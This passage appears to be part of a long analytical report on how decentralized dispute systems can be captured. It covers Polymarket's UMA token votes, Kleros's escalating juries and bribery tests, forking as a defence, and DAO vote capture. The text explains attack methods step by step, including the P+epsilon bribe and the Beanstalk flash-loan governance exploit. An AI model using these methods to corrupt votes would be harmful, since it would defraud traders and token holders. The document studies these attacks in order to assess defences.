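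Voters may have followed the large holder to avoid slashing. *Governance Attack Strikes Polymarket* repeats a less sinister explanation from a user of the social network X, that Polymarket said how it interpreted the rules only after everyone had voted. Voters can change their votes only during the first 24 hours, according to PolymarketGuide, an independent handbook. If the user was right about the timing, the voters learned of Polymarket's interpretation too late to change their votes.

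CoinDesk calls the episode an attack but adds that nobody appears to have made much money from it. That is evidence against the theory that someone bought the ruling to win a bet, but it is not conclusive, because a trader can hold bets in accounts that nobody has linked to their tokens. Polymarket itself said the ruling was wrong, but it is still unclear whether it was corrupt.

### Zelenskyy's suit

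In another market, traders bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. The market drew $242 million in trading volume, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. The first answer, on July 1, was "Yes", but after nine days and several disputes, the final answer was "No".

Either ruling was defensible. A menswear expert told Wired that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit but that most people wouldn't think of it as one. UMA's voters had already ruled in May that a similar outfit was not a suit. In a Schelling game, a past ruling can sway even a voter who thinks it was wrong, because she earns more by matching the other voters and knows that they remember it too.

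Angry traders accused large token holders of voting to protect their bets. The ten largest voters held about 6.5 million tokens, roughly 30 percent of the number usually cast in a vote. The Defiant found no proof of manipulation, and UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, said there was no evidence of any. The votes alone can't show whether the accusation was true, because voters who followed the May ruling would have voted the same way as voters with money on "No".

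More than 57 percent of the trading, about $138 million, took place in the last six days, after the market should have closed. By then everyone could see what Zelenskyy had worn, and traders were largely betting on how the token holders would rule. Because trading continues until the ruling, a slow final vote gives anyone who can influence the result several more days to bet on it, which can make controlling the vote more valuable.

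### Strategy's bitcoin sale

The third dispute was about a rule that Polymarket explained after the deadline. The market asked whether Strategy, the company also known as MicroStrategy, would sell any of its bitcoin by May 31, 2026. On June 1, Strategy disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31, for about $2.5 million. Cross recounts that the price of "Yes" rose to 81 cents within hours. Polymarket then posted a clarification: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." The price fell almost to zero. Two proposals to resolve the market as "No" were disputed, the question went to the token holders, and the market resolved "No".

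Under the written rule, the market would resolve to "Yes" if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin" by the deadline. The rule listed information from the company as a primary source and, as Cross quotes it, set no deadline for that information to appear. On this wording, "Yes" seems the better answer. Polymarket's reading has some merit, since a market that waits for late disclosures might have no clear end. But Polymarket also states that a clarification "cannot change the fundamental intent of the question", and this one replaced the date of the sale with the date of its confirmation.

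Versions of the market with deadlines of June 30 and December 31 resolved "Yes" without dispute, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026). This shows that nobody seriously doubted the sale had happened. It doesn't show that the May ruling was wrong, because the filing appeared well before both deadlines. One trader, who had become the largest holder of "Yes" shares, put his loss at $500,000 and suspected that insiders had profited from the clarification. Cross reports no evidence that they did.

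### The platform's influence over its own judges

Polymarket can influence a vote without holding tokens. In the Trump–Xi market, it declared that there was no "consensus of credible reporting" that Trump and Xi had spoken in March, although Trump had told reporters that they had. Dozens of voters then switched, by Devor's account, and the market resolved "No". The switch may have been sincere, since Chinese state media often report the leaders' calls and had never confirmed a March call. But even voters who disagreed with Polymarket had a reason to switch, because everyone had seen its statement and anyone who expected the others to follow it would expect to lose tokens by voting differently.

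So the voters are formally independent of Polymarket but take much of their guidance from it. In the coding example, this would be like letting the developer send the three engineers a note on how to read the contract after the client had objected, then paying each engineer for agreeing with the other two.

Late clarifications are unusual. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications from market creators in records covering 185,550 questions. Of those he could match exactly to a request for an answer, 83 percent came before anyone had proposed an answer. A clarification at that stage can still hurt traders who bet on an earlier reading, but it gives everyone the same rule before any dispute begins. Clarifications made during a dispute are more dangerous, because by then Polymarket can see who stands to win.

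Polymarket can also refund traders after a vote. Devor describes a case in which it did so and announced, "We firmly believe that UMA got this resolution wrong." In the Ukraine case it refused refunds, saying the market had not failed. A refund can protect traders from a captured vote, but whoever captured the vote keeps the winnings, and Polymarket decides who gets a refund.

Polymarket may now be able to override a vote in some markets, although The Defiant writes that it can't. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026), a security review of code that connects Polymarket's newer contracts to UMA, mentions a separate way for a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator to resolve a market. The audit doesn't describe anyone using it to reverse the token holders' decision, and Nechepurenko cautions that the existence of such a function doesn't show that it has been used. But if Polymarket can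 use it after a vote, Polymarket is the last judge in those markets.

### Who the voters are

Three news organizations studied the voters in 2026. Devor, writing for Barron's, drew a random sample of 50 questions that UMA votes had settled over a four-month period and searched public blockchain data on them with an AI coding tool. In 36 of the 50, at least one voter had a live bet on the question, and in every case the vote matched the bet. Given the sample size, the true share of votes with at least one such voter is probably between 58 and 83 percent.

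The perfect match between bets and votes doesn't prove dishonesty, since a person who believes the answer is "Yes" has reason to bet on it and to vote for it. Still, some honest bettors can be expected to discover that they were wrong and vote against their bets. The sample would have missed any who sold their shares before voting. Comparing bettors with other voters on the same question would be a better test of whether the bets changed any votes.

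The Wall Street Journal also analyzed blockchain data, and Chepkova (2026) summarizes its findings in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*. At least 60 percent of active UMA voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts, and the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power in most disputes. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the answer.

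The two investigations' figures, one in five and 36 in 50, are far apart. They may have covered different periods or used different tests for linking a voter to a bet, but the published summaries don't explain the gap. Both methods would miss a voter who keeps tokens and bets in wallets with no visible connection, so the real number of conflicts could be higher than either figure. It is safer to conclude that conflicts are common than to rely on either figure.

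Cross quotes a Bloomberg finding that nine wallets cast about half of all the tokens that had voted on Polymarket questions over three years. The nine had "essentially always voted together and for the winning position". The voting record would look much the same whether nine well-informed voters kept recognizing the truth, the nine coordinated, or the other voters followed them.

If those nine wallets held half of the stake in a given vote, they would need another 15 percent to reach the threshold. But they could block any other answer by themselves, which gives everyone else a good reason to join them. The figure covers three years of votes, so it doesn't establish that nine holders control half of the voting power today. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reported that they do, during a dispute over whether an interim agreement between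 the US and Iran counted as permanent peace.

Wallets also don't match people one to one. One owner can split tokens among many wallets, which makes control look more dispersed than it is, and a service such as UMA.rocks can combine the tokens of many owners. Chepkova reports that UMA.rocks removed a prominent member known as Scout over allegations of market manipulation. Scout admitted that he regularly voted on markets in which he had bets, and told the Journal that the choice was between "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest". He had a motive for saying so, but traders with money on a question do study its rules closely, and UMA pays other voters very little to do the same.

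### What the two companies reply

Polymarket points out that only 0.21 percent of its markets led to a UMA vote in the year before May 2026, which is good evidence that most markets end without trouble. But this percentage counts a $10,000 market and a $242 million market equally, and the markets that reach a vote are those where somebody thought the answer was worth disputing. The share is small partly because Polymarket runs so many markets. According to Chepkova, more than 1,150 markets had gone to arbitration in 2026 by mid-May, more than in all of 2025.

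Lambur told Barron's that the conflicted votes it had identified "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". If he is right, the same side would have won each time without those votes, which would rule out the simplest kind of capture, in which bettors outvote everyone else.

A recount that leaves out voters with bets wouldn't rule out their influence over the other voters. Suppose an answer wins by 90 percent to 10, and voters with bets cast 20 of the 90 points. Without them it still wins, with 70 of the remaining 80. But suppose those voters announced their choice on Discord before anyone else had decided, and voters with another 50 points followed them to avoid slashing. Without the announcement, the answer might have had only 40 points, short of the 65 percent it needed. The final votes are the same whether or not the others were influenced, so a recount can't distinguish the two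 cases. An investigator would have to compare when the announcements were made with when others first voted or changed their votes.

### What it would cost to buy a ruling

UMA originally estimated the cost of corrupting a vote as the price of 51 percent of its tokens, and the possible gain as the money locked in the contracts that relied on the vote. It now says in its FAQs that an attacker would need 65 percent of all tokens. But only staked tokens count in a vote, so an attack is much cheaper than that figure implies.

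Devor gives the total value of the tokens as about $46 million, or about 90 million tokens at 51 cents each. Suppose holders have staked 20 million of them. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* puts the typical vote before the 2023 upgrade at 18 to 20 million tokens, and The Defiant's figures imply a similar number for 2025.

| How the attacker reaches 65 percent | Tokens needed | Cost at 51 cents | Loss if resold 20 percent lower |
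|---|---|---|---|
| Buys 65 percent of all tokens | 59 million | $30 million | $6 million |
| Buys unstaked tokens and stakes them beside the existing 20 million | 37 million | $19 million | $3.8 million |
| Buys tokens from people who already vote | 13 million | $6.6 million | $1.3 million |

These are rough figures, and they don't account for how much an attacker would drive up the price by trying to buy 37 million tokens, about two-fifths of the supply. But an attacker could avoid buying most of the tokens by persuading holders to delegate their votes, or could try a bribe that in theory costs nothing if it works.

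The last column matters because an attacker can sell the tokens afterwards. If he buys x tokens at price p and the price then falls by a fraction d, the attack costs him xpd. UMA's security argument traditionally assumed that a corrupt ruling would make the token worthless, so d would equal 1. In the *DVM 2.0 FAQ*, UMA concedes that this is "probably not entirely true" and that attackers could likely sell their tokens for something. The week-long wait to withdraw tokens does little to prevent this if traders disagree about whether the ruling was corrupt, as they did after the suit vote.

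The gain is harder to estimate. Press accounts often suggest it by citing a market's trading volume, which can overstate it because volume counts the same share again each time it changes hands. The suit market's $242 million of volume was more than twice the $95 million value of all UMA tokens at the time, but that doesn't show that an attack would have been profitable. Suppose a market holds $1,000 to back 1,000 "Yes" shares and 1,000 "No" shares. If the "Yes" shares change hands 20 times at 50 cents, the volume is $10,000, but a wrong ruling can still shift only $1,000. *SoK* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025), a survey of prediction markets, explains that winners receive money only from losing traders or from a limited fund set aside before trading begins.

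An attacker also gains only on the shares he owns, and that gain can be far smaller than the market's volume. In the Strategy market, the largest holder of "Yes" shares lost about $500,000. The Defiant put the volume at more than $60 million and Cross put it at $175.2 million, so the loss was less than 1 percent of even the lower figure.

An attacker who bought shares at 10 cents would need about 1.5 million of them to recover a loss of $1.3 million on tokens. The shares would cost $150,000 and pay $1.5 million if he won. He would have to find people willing to sell that many at 10 cents, and his buying would raise the price and might alert other voters. This looks like a risky investment for an outsider who plans to corrupt one vote.

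Someone who already owns tokens and earns income by staking them doesn't need to buy any, and he can use the same tokens in every dispute, of which there were more than 11 a day in March 2026. If other voters tend to follow him, he may also need far less than 65 percent. His main cost is the damage that a bad ruling does to the value of his tokens. But a voter with 5 percent of the tokens bears only 5 percent of the total loss, while he keeps all the winnings from his own bet. The total value of the tokens also fell by about half between the suit dispute and May 2026, so large holders had less to lose.

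### The state of reform in late 2026

UMA's main reform so far restricts who can take the first step of the chain: in August 2025 its token holders approved a whitelist of accounts that may propose answers. According to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025), the whitelist began with 37 addresses, belonging to employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the company behind UMA, and to users who had made more than 20 proposals with over 95 percent accuracy. Before the change, proposers had often submitted answers too soon, which lost them their bonds and delayed markets by up to four days.

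The whitelist does nothing to limit large token holders, although The Block links the change to worries about them. Anyone can still dispute a proposal, and anyone who stakes tokens can still vote. The whitelist may even give the first answer more weight. PolymarketGuide's *What Changed?* warns that the proposer will now usually know more than the disputer and that voters may treat the discussion before a proposal as precedent.

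Work on a replacement for the vote has stalled. In 2025 Polymarket and UMA announced that they were working on a new system with EigenLayer, another blockchain project. Cross reports that EigenLayer's developer, Eigen Labs, later told Bloomberg the work was "on pause" because Polymarket had focused on expanding its markets. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, called the current process "messy" in 2026 and indicated that improvements were coming. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, July 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation.

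OpenZeppelin's audit, also from July, shows that the newer contracts still send disputes to UMA's token holders. The contracts also add a requirement that an approved account record the final answer, but they set no limit on how long a market can wait for it. A party that couldn't win the vote might therefore benefit if that account failed to act.

Polymarket no longer sends every question to the voters. By November 2026 it was using automatic price data from the company Chainlink to settle bets on whether an asset's price would rise or fall over a fixed period. Those questions leave little room for interpretation and were never the main source of trouble. On Polymarket's separate US platform, its own staff resolve the markets, according to PolymarketGuide's *What is an Oracle?*, and its rival Kalshi also keeps the final say on its bets. Both arrangements remove the votes that an attacker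 could buy, but they require traders to trust the company that runs the market. On Polymarket's international platform, where most of its trading takes place, a second dispute over a question like the one about Zelenskyy's suit still goes to the token holders.

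## Kleros: juries that grow with each appeal

UMA asks all its token holders to vote on every dispute that reaches them. Kleros, a court on the Ethereum blockchain that began with a pilot in 2018, starts with a small random jury and calls a larger one each time somebody appeals. A briber who wins over two of three jurors then needs four of seven, then eight of 15, and so on. This makes most bribes more expensive, but there has to be a last round, and whoever controls it also controls the pay of every juror in the earlier rounds.

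### How a case moves up

Anyone can become a juror by staking PNK, Kleros's token. The software draws jurors at random, with chances proportional to their stakes (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021, *Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2*). Someone with 20 percent of the staked tokens casts about 20 percent of the votes on average and can fill several seats on the same jury. Kleros allows this because a limit of one vote per account would reward anyone who spread tokens over many accounts.

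Each appeal goes to twice as many jurors as the previous round, plus one. A jury that starts with three members therefore has 4 × 2^k − 1 members after k appeals. Suppose the developer and client in the coding example use Kleros and each juror earns $10.

| Round | Jurors | Jury fees | Chance that a holder of 40% of the stake fills most seats | Chance for a holder of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | $30 | 35% | 65% |
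| 2 | 7 | $70 | 29% | 71% |
| 3 | 15 | $150 | 21% | 79% |
| 4 | 31 | $310 | 13% | 87% |
| 5 | 63 | $630 | 5% | 95% |
| 6 | 127 | $1,270 | 1% | 99% |

Larger juries protect the court from someone who holds a minority of the stake, but they help someone who holds a majority. Someone with 60 percent of the stake loses the first round about a third of the time, but can then appeal until the jury is large enough to reflect the stake.

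Once a jury passes a set size, the next appeal moves from a specialized court to a broader one, and eventually to the General Court. More people stake tokens there, so it is harder to dominate, but they know less about the subject. Under the General Court's policy, jurors should uphold the lower ruling if they lack the skills to judge the case and see no evidence of an attack. The policy's example is a dispute over a Korean translation that reaches jurors who don't read Korean. So a bribed ruling could survive an appeal to honest jurors if the bribe left no trace.

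The final result determines what the jurors in every round earn. Suppose seven jurors each deposit $20 and vote five to two for the client. If the client wins the last appeal, the two dissenters lose their deposits, and the other five split that $40 and the $70 in fees, receiving $22 each. If the developer wins, the five lose their deposits, and the two dissenters split that $100 and the same fees, receiving $85 each. A juror who expects an appeal should therefore try to predict the last jury's decision and ignore how her own colleagues are voting.

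### Who pays for an appeal

Some contracts that use Kleros make the appellant pay for the larger jury. Others require both sides to deposit the fees, and the winner gets a refund. Under the second rule, a side that fails to pay loses by default, even if it won the previous round. A rich party could therefore win by appealing until its opponent ran out of money.

Kleros tries to prevent this by letting outsiders pay a side's fees in return for a share of the other side's money. Suppose an appeal to 15 jurors costs $150. Backers of the side that won the last round put up $300, which covers the $150 in fees and a $150 stake. Backers of the side that lost put up $450, which covers the same fees and a $300 stake. The backers of whichever side wins the appeal get their money back and take the other side's stake. Backing the previous winner is therefore profitable on average if its chance of winning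 the appeal is above 50 percent, and backing the previous loser if its chance is above 75 percent.

These odds reward backers for defending a correct ruling but can discourage them from challenging a corrupt one. If the developer has bribed the first jury, the client's backers won't fund an appeal when they see more than a one in four chance that someone has captured the final jury too. Lesaege and colleagues acknowledge that outside funding doesn't fully solve the problem of access to appeals, because backers as a group always lose money to the jurors.

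### A bribe that can cost nothing

Random selection makes it hard to bribe jurors in advance, since nobody knows who they will be. But a briber can publicly offer money to whoever is chosen. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes the most troubling version, which the computer scientist Andrew Miller came up with and which works on any Schelling game.

Suppose 101 people vote on a question, and everyone on the majority side earns a reward P of $10. The briber wants the false answer to win. He promises that if the true answer wins, he will pay $11 (P plus a small extra amount, epsilon) to each person who voted for the false one. If the false answer wins, he pays nothing.

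| Your vote | Most others vote for the true answer | Most others vote for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| True | P ($10) | 0 |
| False, without the promise | 0 | P ($10) |
| False, with the promise | P + epsilon ($11) | P ($10) |

Without the promise, each voter does best by joining the majority. With it, voting for the false answer pays more in both columns. If all the voters believe the promise and care only about money, they all vote for the false answer, and the briber owes them nothing. A voter has reason to vote for the false answer even if she expects the attack to fail, because that is when she earns the most for doing so.

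The briber needs enough money to make the promise believable. In the worst case, he loses by one vote and owes $11 to each of 50 people, or $550. He can lock that sum in a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that pays out automatically, and take it back if the false answer wins. If voters on the losing side also forfeited a $20 deposit, he would have to promise $31 each and lock up $1,550, but a successful attack would still be free.

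Buterin points out that Bitcoin has the same weakness. At the time, its miners, who run the computers that record transactions, earned 25 bitcoin for extending the version of the record that prevailed and nothing for extending another. An attacker could have promised 25.01 bitcoin to anyone who extended a losing version. Bitcoin has survived anyway, and he suggests that enough miners may be altruistic that attackers can't be sure of succeeding.

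Voters could try to make the briber pay. If 60 of the 101 agreed to vote for the true answer and the other 41 voted for the false one, the truth would win and the briber would owe the 41 a total of $451. But each of the 60 could earn $1 more by switching, and if ten of them did, the false answer would win and nobody would collect the bribe.

A rival briber is a more promising defence. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* argues that even the basic vote may be somewhat resistant to such attacks. Suppose someone else promises $12 to everyone who votes for the true answer if the false one wins. Each voter now wants to be on the losing side, and is indifferent between the two answers when the truth has a two in three chance of winning. The higher bidder can therefore still lose, and one of the two bribers has to pay whichever answer wins.

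### The juror whose vote decides the case

The payoff table leaves out the case where the other 100 voters split evenly. The remaining voter then decides the result and earns $10 either way, because the side she joins becomes the majority. She gets no bribe for choosing the false answer, because the bribe is paid only if that answer loses. So voting with the briber never earns her less than voting for the truth, but it doesn't always earn her more. A voter who cares even slightly about the ruling would choose the truth if she knew her vote was decisive.

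In practice she has to guess. Let q be the chance that the truth wins whatever she does, r the chance that the false answer does, and t the chance that her vote decides. Let v be what a false ruling would cost her, perhaps because it troubles her or because it lowers the value of her tokens. Taking the bribe is worthwhile if

q × epsilon + r × P > t × v.

Suppose she thinks each of the other voters has a 50 percent chance of taking the bribe. On a jury of three, her vote decides the ruling half the time, and she refuses the bribe if a false ruling would cost her more than $5.50. On a jury of 101, her vote decides the ruling about 8 percent of the time, and that threshold rises to about $64. The objection is therefore good for small juries but gets weaker as the jury grows.

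A briber can also pay a juror extra if their vote is decisive. *Bribing Voters* (Ernesto Dal Bó, 2007) analyzes this kind of offer, which works on ordinary committees that don't reward members for agreeing. Suppose each of the three engineers in the coding example would lose $1,000 if the panel approved bad code. The developer promises $1,001 to any engineer whose vote for approval is decisive, and $1 to any engineer who votes for approval without deciding the result.

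If the other two engineers split their votes, the third gets $1,001 for approving the code and bears the $1,000 loss, so she comes out $1 ahead. If the other two agree, her vote changes nothing, and she still gains $1 by approving. All three therefore approve the code. Because the vote is unanimous, no single vote was decisive, and the developer pays only $3 for a ruling that costs the engineers $3,000 in total. They would all be better off if they could bind themselves to refuse. The bribe becomes expensive if they mind voting dishonestly even when it makes no difference, because the developer then has to compensate each of them for that too.

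A secret ballot defeats the offer if the developer can't learn how each engineer voted and the engineers can't prove it. An engineer could then promise to approve the code, vote against it and still claim the money. Publishing the vote count weakens this protection, since a unanimous result reveals every vote. The developer could offer each engineer $1 for a 3–0 vote in its favour. All three might accept if each expected the others to, but an engineer who thought her vote might decide the case would now have good reason to reject the code.

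Kleros can't provide that kind of secrecy because, like UMA, it can hide votes only until voting ends. Lesaege and colleagues explain that even a system that never published votes would have trouble hiding them, because it pays jurors according to how they voted. A juror can also publicly commit herself to an answer before voting ends. *Cryptoeconomics in Kleros* describes how she could sign a smart contract with herself that destroys a deposit if she votes differently.

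### Letting the next round judge the last

Buterin considers a remedy in which a later round decides who was right. Voters in round 1 earn their reward for agreeing with round 2, voters in round 2 for agreeing with round 3, and so on without end. To attack for free, a briber who corrupts round 1 would also have to make a believable promise to the voters in every later round.

But he can pay for one later round outright. Suppose he gives $11 to each of the 101 voters in round 10, whoever wins, for a total of $1,111. Voters in round 9 expect round 10 to favor the false answer, so they vote for it to earn their reward. Voters in round 8 expect this of round 9, and so on back to round 1. Paying for one round thus gets him all ten, and he could get a thousand for about the same sum. This is an extreme form of the problem in which lower judges adjust their rulings to suit a captured final arbiter.

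The number of rounds also matters less than it seems, because people value a distant reward less than an immediate one. If voters discount the future by 1 percent a round, an endless series of $10 rewards is worth about $1,000 today. A single vote with a $1,000 deposit would therefore give similar protection. Buterin prefers this simpler approach, which he credits to Paul Sztorc. In Sztorc's version, voters can lose more of their deposits the closer the vote is.

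Kleros uses a finite series of rounds and adds a bonus for resisting a bribe. If everyone else on a jury of M takes the bribe and the final ruling goes against them, the one honest juror collects all their deposits. Kleros's handbook, *Dispute Revolution*, calls her the "lone voice of reason". With a deposit of d each, she gains (M − 1)d, while each bribed juror loses d. The briber therefore has to promise each juror more than Md, or more than M²d for the whole jury, leaving fees aside. That is nine deposits for a jury of three and 3,969 for a jury of 63.

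An honest juror gets the bonus only if a later jury proves them right. A briber can get around this by promising to pay only the jurors in whichever round turns out to be the last. In earlier rounds this offer is a gamble, because the jurors get nothing if someone appeals and the truth wins in the end. But jurors in a round that nobody can appeal know that no later jury will prove them right, so the basic attack works there as it would in a single vote.

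### Bribing jurors over pictures of dogs

Kleros tested its defences in 2018 with a pilot called Doges on Trial. Users submitted pictures of "doge", an internet meme of a Shiba Inu dog, for a list. Anyone could challenge a picture, and jurors then decided whether it showed a doge. To attract attackers, the organizers offered 2 ether (Ethereum's currency) and a digital collectible to anyone who got a picture of a cat onto the list. They later raised the prize to 50 ether, according to lexdao's *The Case of the 50 ETH Doge*. Five appeals, the maximum in the pilot, would have cost 2.43 ether in jury fees, more than the first prize but far less than the second.

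By late October 2018, users had submitted 1,035 pictures and disputed 135 of them, and jurors had cast 905 votes. Kleros's *Doges on Trial* reports that the votes came from a small group, since only 49 accounts had staked tokens. In the median session, the largest account held 32 percent of the stake.

The first bribes were promises written on the pictures. Few jurors accepted them, because they had no reason to trust an anonymous stranger to pay. One user, Tristan Roberts, offered 0.3 ether for votes and told CoinDesk (2018) that it was "practically impossible to keep bribing the jurors", because the bribes would cost more than he could win. At least one cat seems to have got onto the list. Kleros's own company, not the jury, had the final say on whether a picture qualified for the prize.

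Attackers then tried P + epsilon bribes backed by smart contracts. In six disputes, they offered the bribe to jurors in the first two rounds. It usually failed at once, but in Dispute 75 it won both rounds. A community member then appealed to a third jury, which was offered no bribe and rejected the picture 14 to 0. The defence worked because someone was willing to pay for that appeal, which would have cost about 0.15 ether at the pilot's usual fee, although the difference between winning and losing was only 0.09 ether for the original challenger.

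Dispute 94 was a harder test. The attacker promised to pay only jurors in the last round, and the case went through all five appeals.

| Round | Jurors drawn | Votes with the briber | Votes against | Share with the briber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 0% |
| 3 | 15 | 3 | 12 | 20% |
| 4 | 31 | 5 | 26 | 16% |
| 5 | 63 | 22 | 31 | 42% |
| 6 | 127 | 24 | 98 | 20% |

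In the sixth round, jurors knew that nobody could appeal, so in theory they couldn't lose by taking the bribe, but four out of five votes went against it. Across all the disputes in which the bribe was guaranteed, it won 33 of 163 votes. Kleros calculates that if half of the tokens had belonged to people who would accept the bribe, the chance of it winning so few votes would have been less than one in a million.

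That calculation treats every vote as a separate decision, but one person could cast many of them. A juror with 32 percent of the stake would have cast about 39 of the last 122 votes, so all 24 votes for the briber could have come from one person. Of ten jurors who voted at least twice on disputes with these bribes, eight always voted the same way. Kleros acknowledges that the result may describe the people who took part more than jurors in general. The jump to 42 percent in the fifth round, where the bribe was less attractive than in the sixth, also suggests that the votes depended heavily on which jurors were drawn.

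Kleros gives several reasons why jurors may have refused. They were early supporters who wanted the project to succeed, and some of them said the bribes were too small. Understanding the offer took effort, and they had to trust the attacker's code. These reasons might not protect a court with larger sums at stake and jurors motivated by money. An AI judge would read the contract and work out the odds more easily than a person.

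Absent jurors were another weakness. In the second round of Dispute 74, only two of the seven jurors voted, one on each side, so a single vote was enough to force a tie. Votes in the pilot were also visible as soon as jurors cast them, but Kleros's *Doges on Trial Part 3* found no clear sign of copying. If jurors had been following the count, few would have voted for the losing side once the majority was settled. Eleven did, compared with about 13 expected by chance.

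"Doge" was also the title of Venice's chief magistrate, and when a user submitted a portrait of one, all three jurors rejected it. Kleros suggests that a juror who knew this might still have voted "not doge" because she didn't expect the others to know it. Another portrait, submitted with a text explaining the title, won 3–0 and then 7–0 on appeal. A party can therefore influence such a jury, honestly or dishonestly, by changing what each juror thinks the others know.

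### The Unslashed insurance cases

The most serious accusation against Kleros concerns Unslashed Finance, which sold insurance against cryptocurrency losses. Investors put money into a pool that paid valid claims, and anyone could challenge a claim and send it to a Kleros jury. UST, a token meant to hold its value at $1, collapsed in May 2022. Kleros's *How the UST Depeg Opened a New Chapter in the History of Insurance* reports that the collapse led to 82 of the 84 claims Unslashed had received. The article also acknowledges the tension between protecting the investors' money and using it to pay claims.

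*The Kleros experiment has failed*, a post by the blogger deepfivalue, alleges that accounts linked to one of Kleros's founders had hundreds of ether in the insurance pool and cast more than 51 percent of the votes in several rounds of case 1170, where they voted to reject the claim. The buyer had taken out insurance on April 1, suffered a loss later that day and filed a claim on April 6. The post says that Unslashed uploaded a policy with a ten-day waiting period several days after the claim, but that one of the linked accounts told the jury the policy had already been available at the time of the loss.

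The post describes two other cases. In case 1211, over a $1.6 million loss, the linked accounts had voted against the claimant in both rounds so far. In case 1213, they first voted to reject the claim on the ground that the claimant had not proved ownership in time, but one of them changed its vote in a later round and the claim succeeded. That change is hard to reconcile with a simple plan to deny every claim, though it doesn't explain the votes in the other two cases.

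The blogger was involved in case 1170 and says he is biased. His evidence for the founder's identity is a chain of linked accounts, one of which had bought a blockchain name resembling the founder's. No court or independent investigator appears to have tested this evidence.

Kleros doesn't seem to have published a formal reply. A post on its forum, *Valuable discussion / suggesions / actionable points from various Telegram chats*, quotes an answer from a chat group without naming the speaker. He said that the share of tokens staked had been low, that the court faced "a serious attacker", and that he "just encouraged people to stake". The post identifies the attacker as the blogger, a trader who by then was in custody awaiting trial over a different matter. In the quoted answer, the speaker doesn't say whether the founder had money in the pool or voted on the claims.

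The forum poster accepted the explanation at first. After looking further, he concluded there was a lot of evidence that a core team member had increased his stake in the court, and asked why Kleros had not announced it. Buying votes to stop an attacker leaves the same record on the blockchain as buying them to protect an investment. The two would have been easier to tell apart if the team member had disclosed his stake beforehand and stayed out of cases that affected his own money.

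If the allegation is true, appealing within the same court would have done little good. Someone who holds more than half the stake is more likely to control a larger jury, and doesn't need to bribe anyone. The random draw depends only on how many tokens a juror has staked, so it doesn't exclude jurors with money on the outcome.

One response is to limit each person to one vote. Lesaege and colleagues planned an option to draw jurors from Proof of Humanity, a list of verified people, but Kleros juries settle disputes over who belongs on it. *Accord* (2026), a proposal for a similar court on another blockchain, uses stakes only to draw jurors and gives each juror an equal vote. This would stop a large holder from casting several votes through one account, but it changes little if he can divide his tokens among many accounts without the court being able to tell that they are all his.

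### Forking as the last defence

If someone captures the General Court itself, Kleros's remaining defence is a fork, in which users copy the system, reverse the bad ruling in the copy and start sending their disputes there. If most people follow, the attacker is left with a majority of the tokens in a court that few people use. Lesaege and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that Kleros had no formal procedure for a fork, though users could still organize one themselves.

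They proposed a final round in which all token holders vote on the case. Each holder also states how much support a losing answer would need for her to join its supporters in a fork. Suppose holders of 60 percent of the tokens choose one answer and holders of 40 percent choose another. On the losing side, holders of 20 percent of all tokens would join a fork of any size, holders of another 10 percent would join if it had at least 25 percent of the tokens, and holders of the last 10 percent would join only if it had 45 percent. The last group stays because the losing side has only 40 percent in total. The other two groups leave together with 30 percent of the tokens.

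Stating these thresholds in advance means people don't have to guess whether others will follow them, and a holder who sees only an honest disagreement can stay put. A simple majority vote on whether to fork would be useless against an attacker who already controlled most of the tokens.

But forking can't undo a ruling that has already been carried out. It copies the court and its tokens, but not the insurance pool or payment in dispute. Under the proposal, that money is paid out according to the main version's ruling, which the attacker won. Lesaege and colleagues also suggest writing contracts so that the parties can move to the new court, but this requires everyone's consent, and a party that has just won a corrupt ruling has no reason to give it. In 2016, Ethereum's users did reverse a theft from an investment fund called The DAO, but they did it by forking the entire blockchain, which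 copied the money too.

A fork can deter an attack only by threatening the value of the attacker's tokens. If he holds $2 million worth and a false ruling would bring him $500,000, the threat should deter him, provided he believes users will leave. If the ruling is worth $3 million, he can lose every token and still come out $1 million ahead.

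## Buying and renting votes in DAOs

UMA's and Kleros's token holders settle other people's disputes. In a DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, token holders also run the organization by voting on proposals, which software then carries out. Compound, a lending service on Ethereum, is a typical example. According to its documentation, holders of its COMP token can vote to change the system's settings, support new markets or add new functions.

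A vote of a DAO's token holders is a final arbiter because it can overrule everyone who works for the DAO. If the three engineers in the coding example reported to a DAO, its token holders could reverse their ruling, replace them or rewrite the rules they apply. The vote usually controls the treasury too, so someone who captures it can vote to pay himself, whereas he would need bets on the outcome to profit from capturing a Polymarket vote.

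### Votes borrowed for a single transaction

Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, let its token holders pass an urgent proposal immediately if two-thirds of the voting power supported it. In April 2022, an attacker used this rule to take the project's funds:

1. The attacker deposited enough tokens to submit a proposal transferring Beanstalk's assets to himself, then waited the required 24 hours.
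2. He took out a flash loan of over $1 billion. A flash loan needs no collateral, because the software cancels the whole transaction if the borrower doesn't repay within it.
3. He deposited the borrowed money in Beanstalk, which gave him more than two-thirds of the voting power.
4. He passed the proposal, received the assets and repaid the loan.

Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* explains that the last three steps took place in one transaction. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* puts the loss at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at $76 million. His costs were the fees and the tokens he needed to submit the proposal. A vote buyer can lose money if the attack ruins the token, but this attacker had repaid the billion dollars before anyone else could react.

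### Votes bought on the open market

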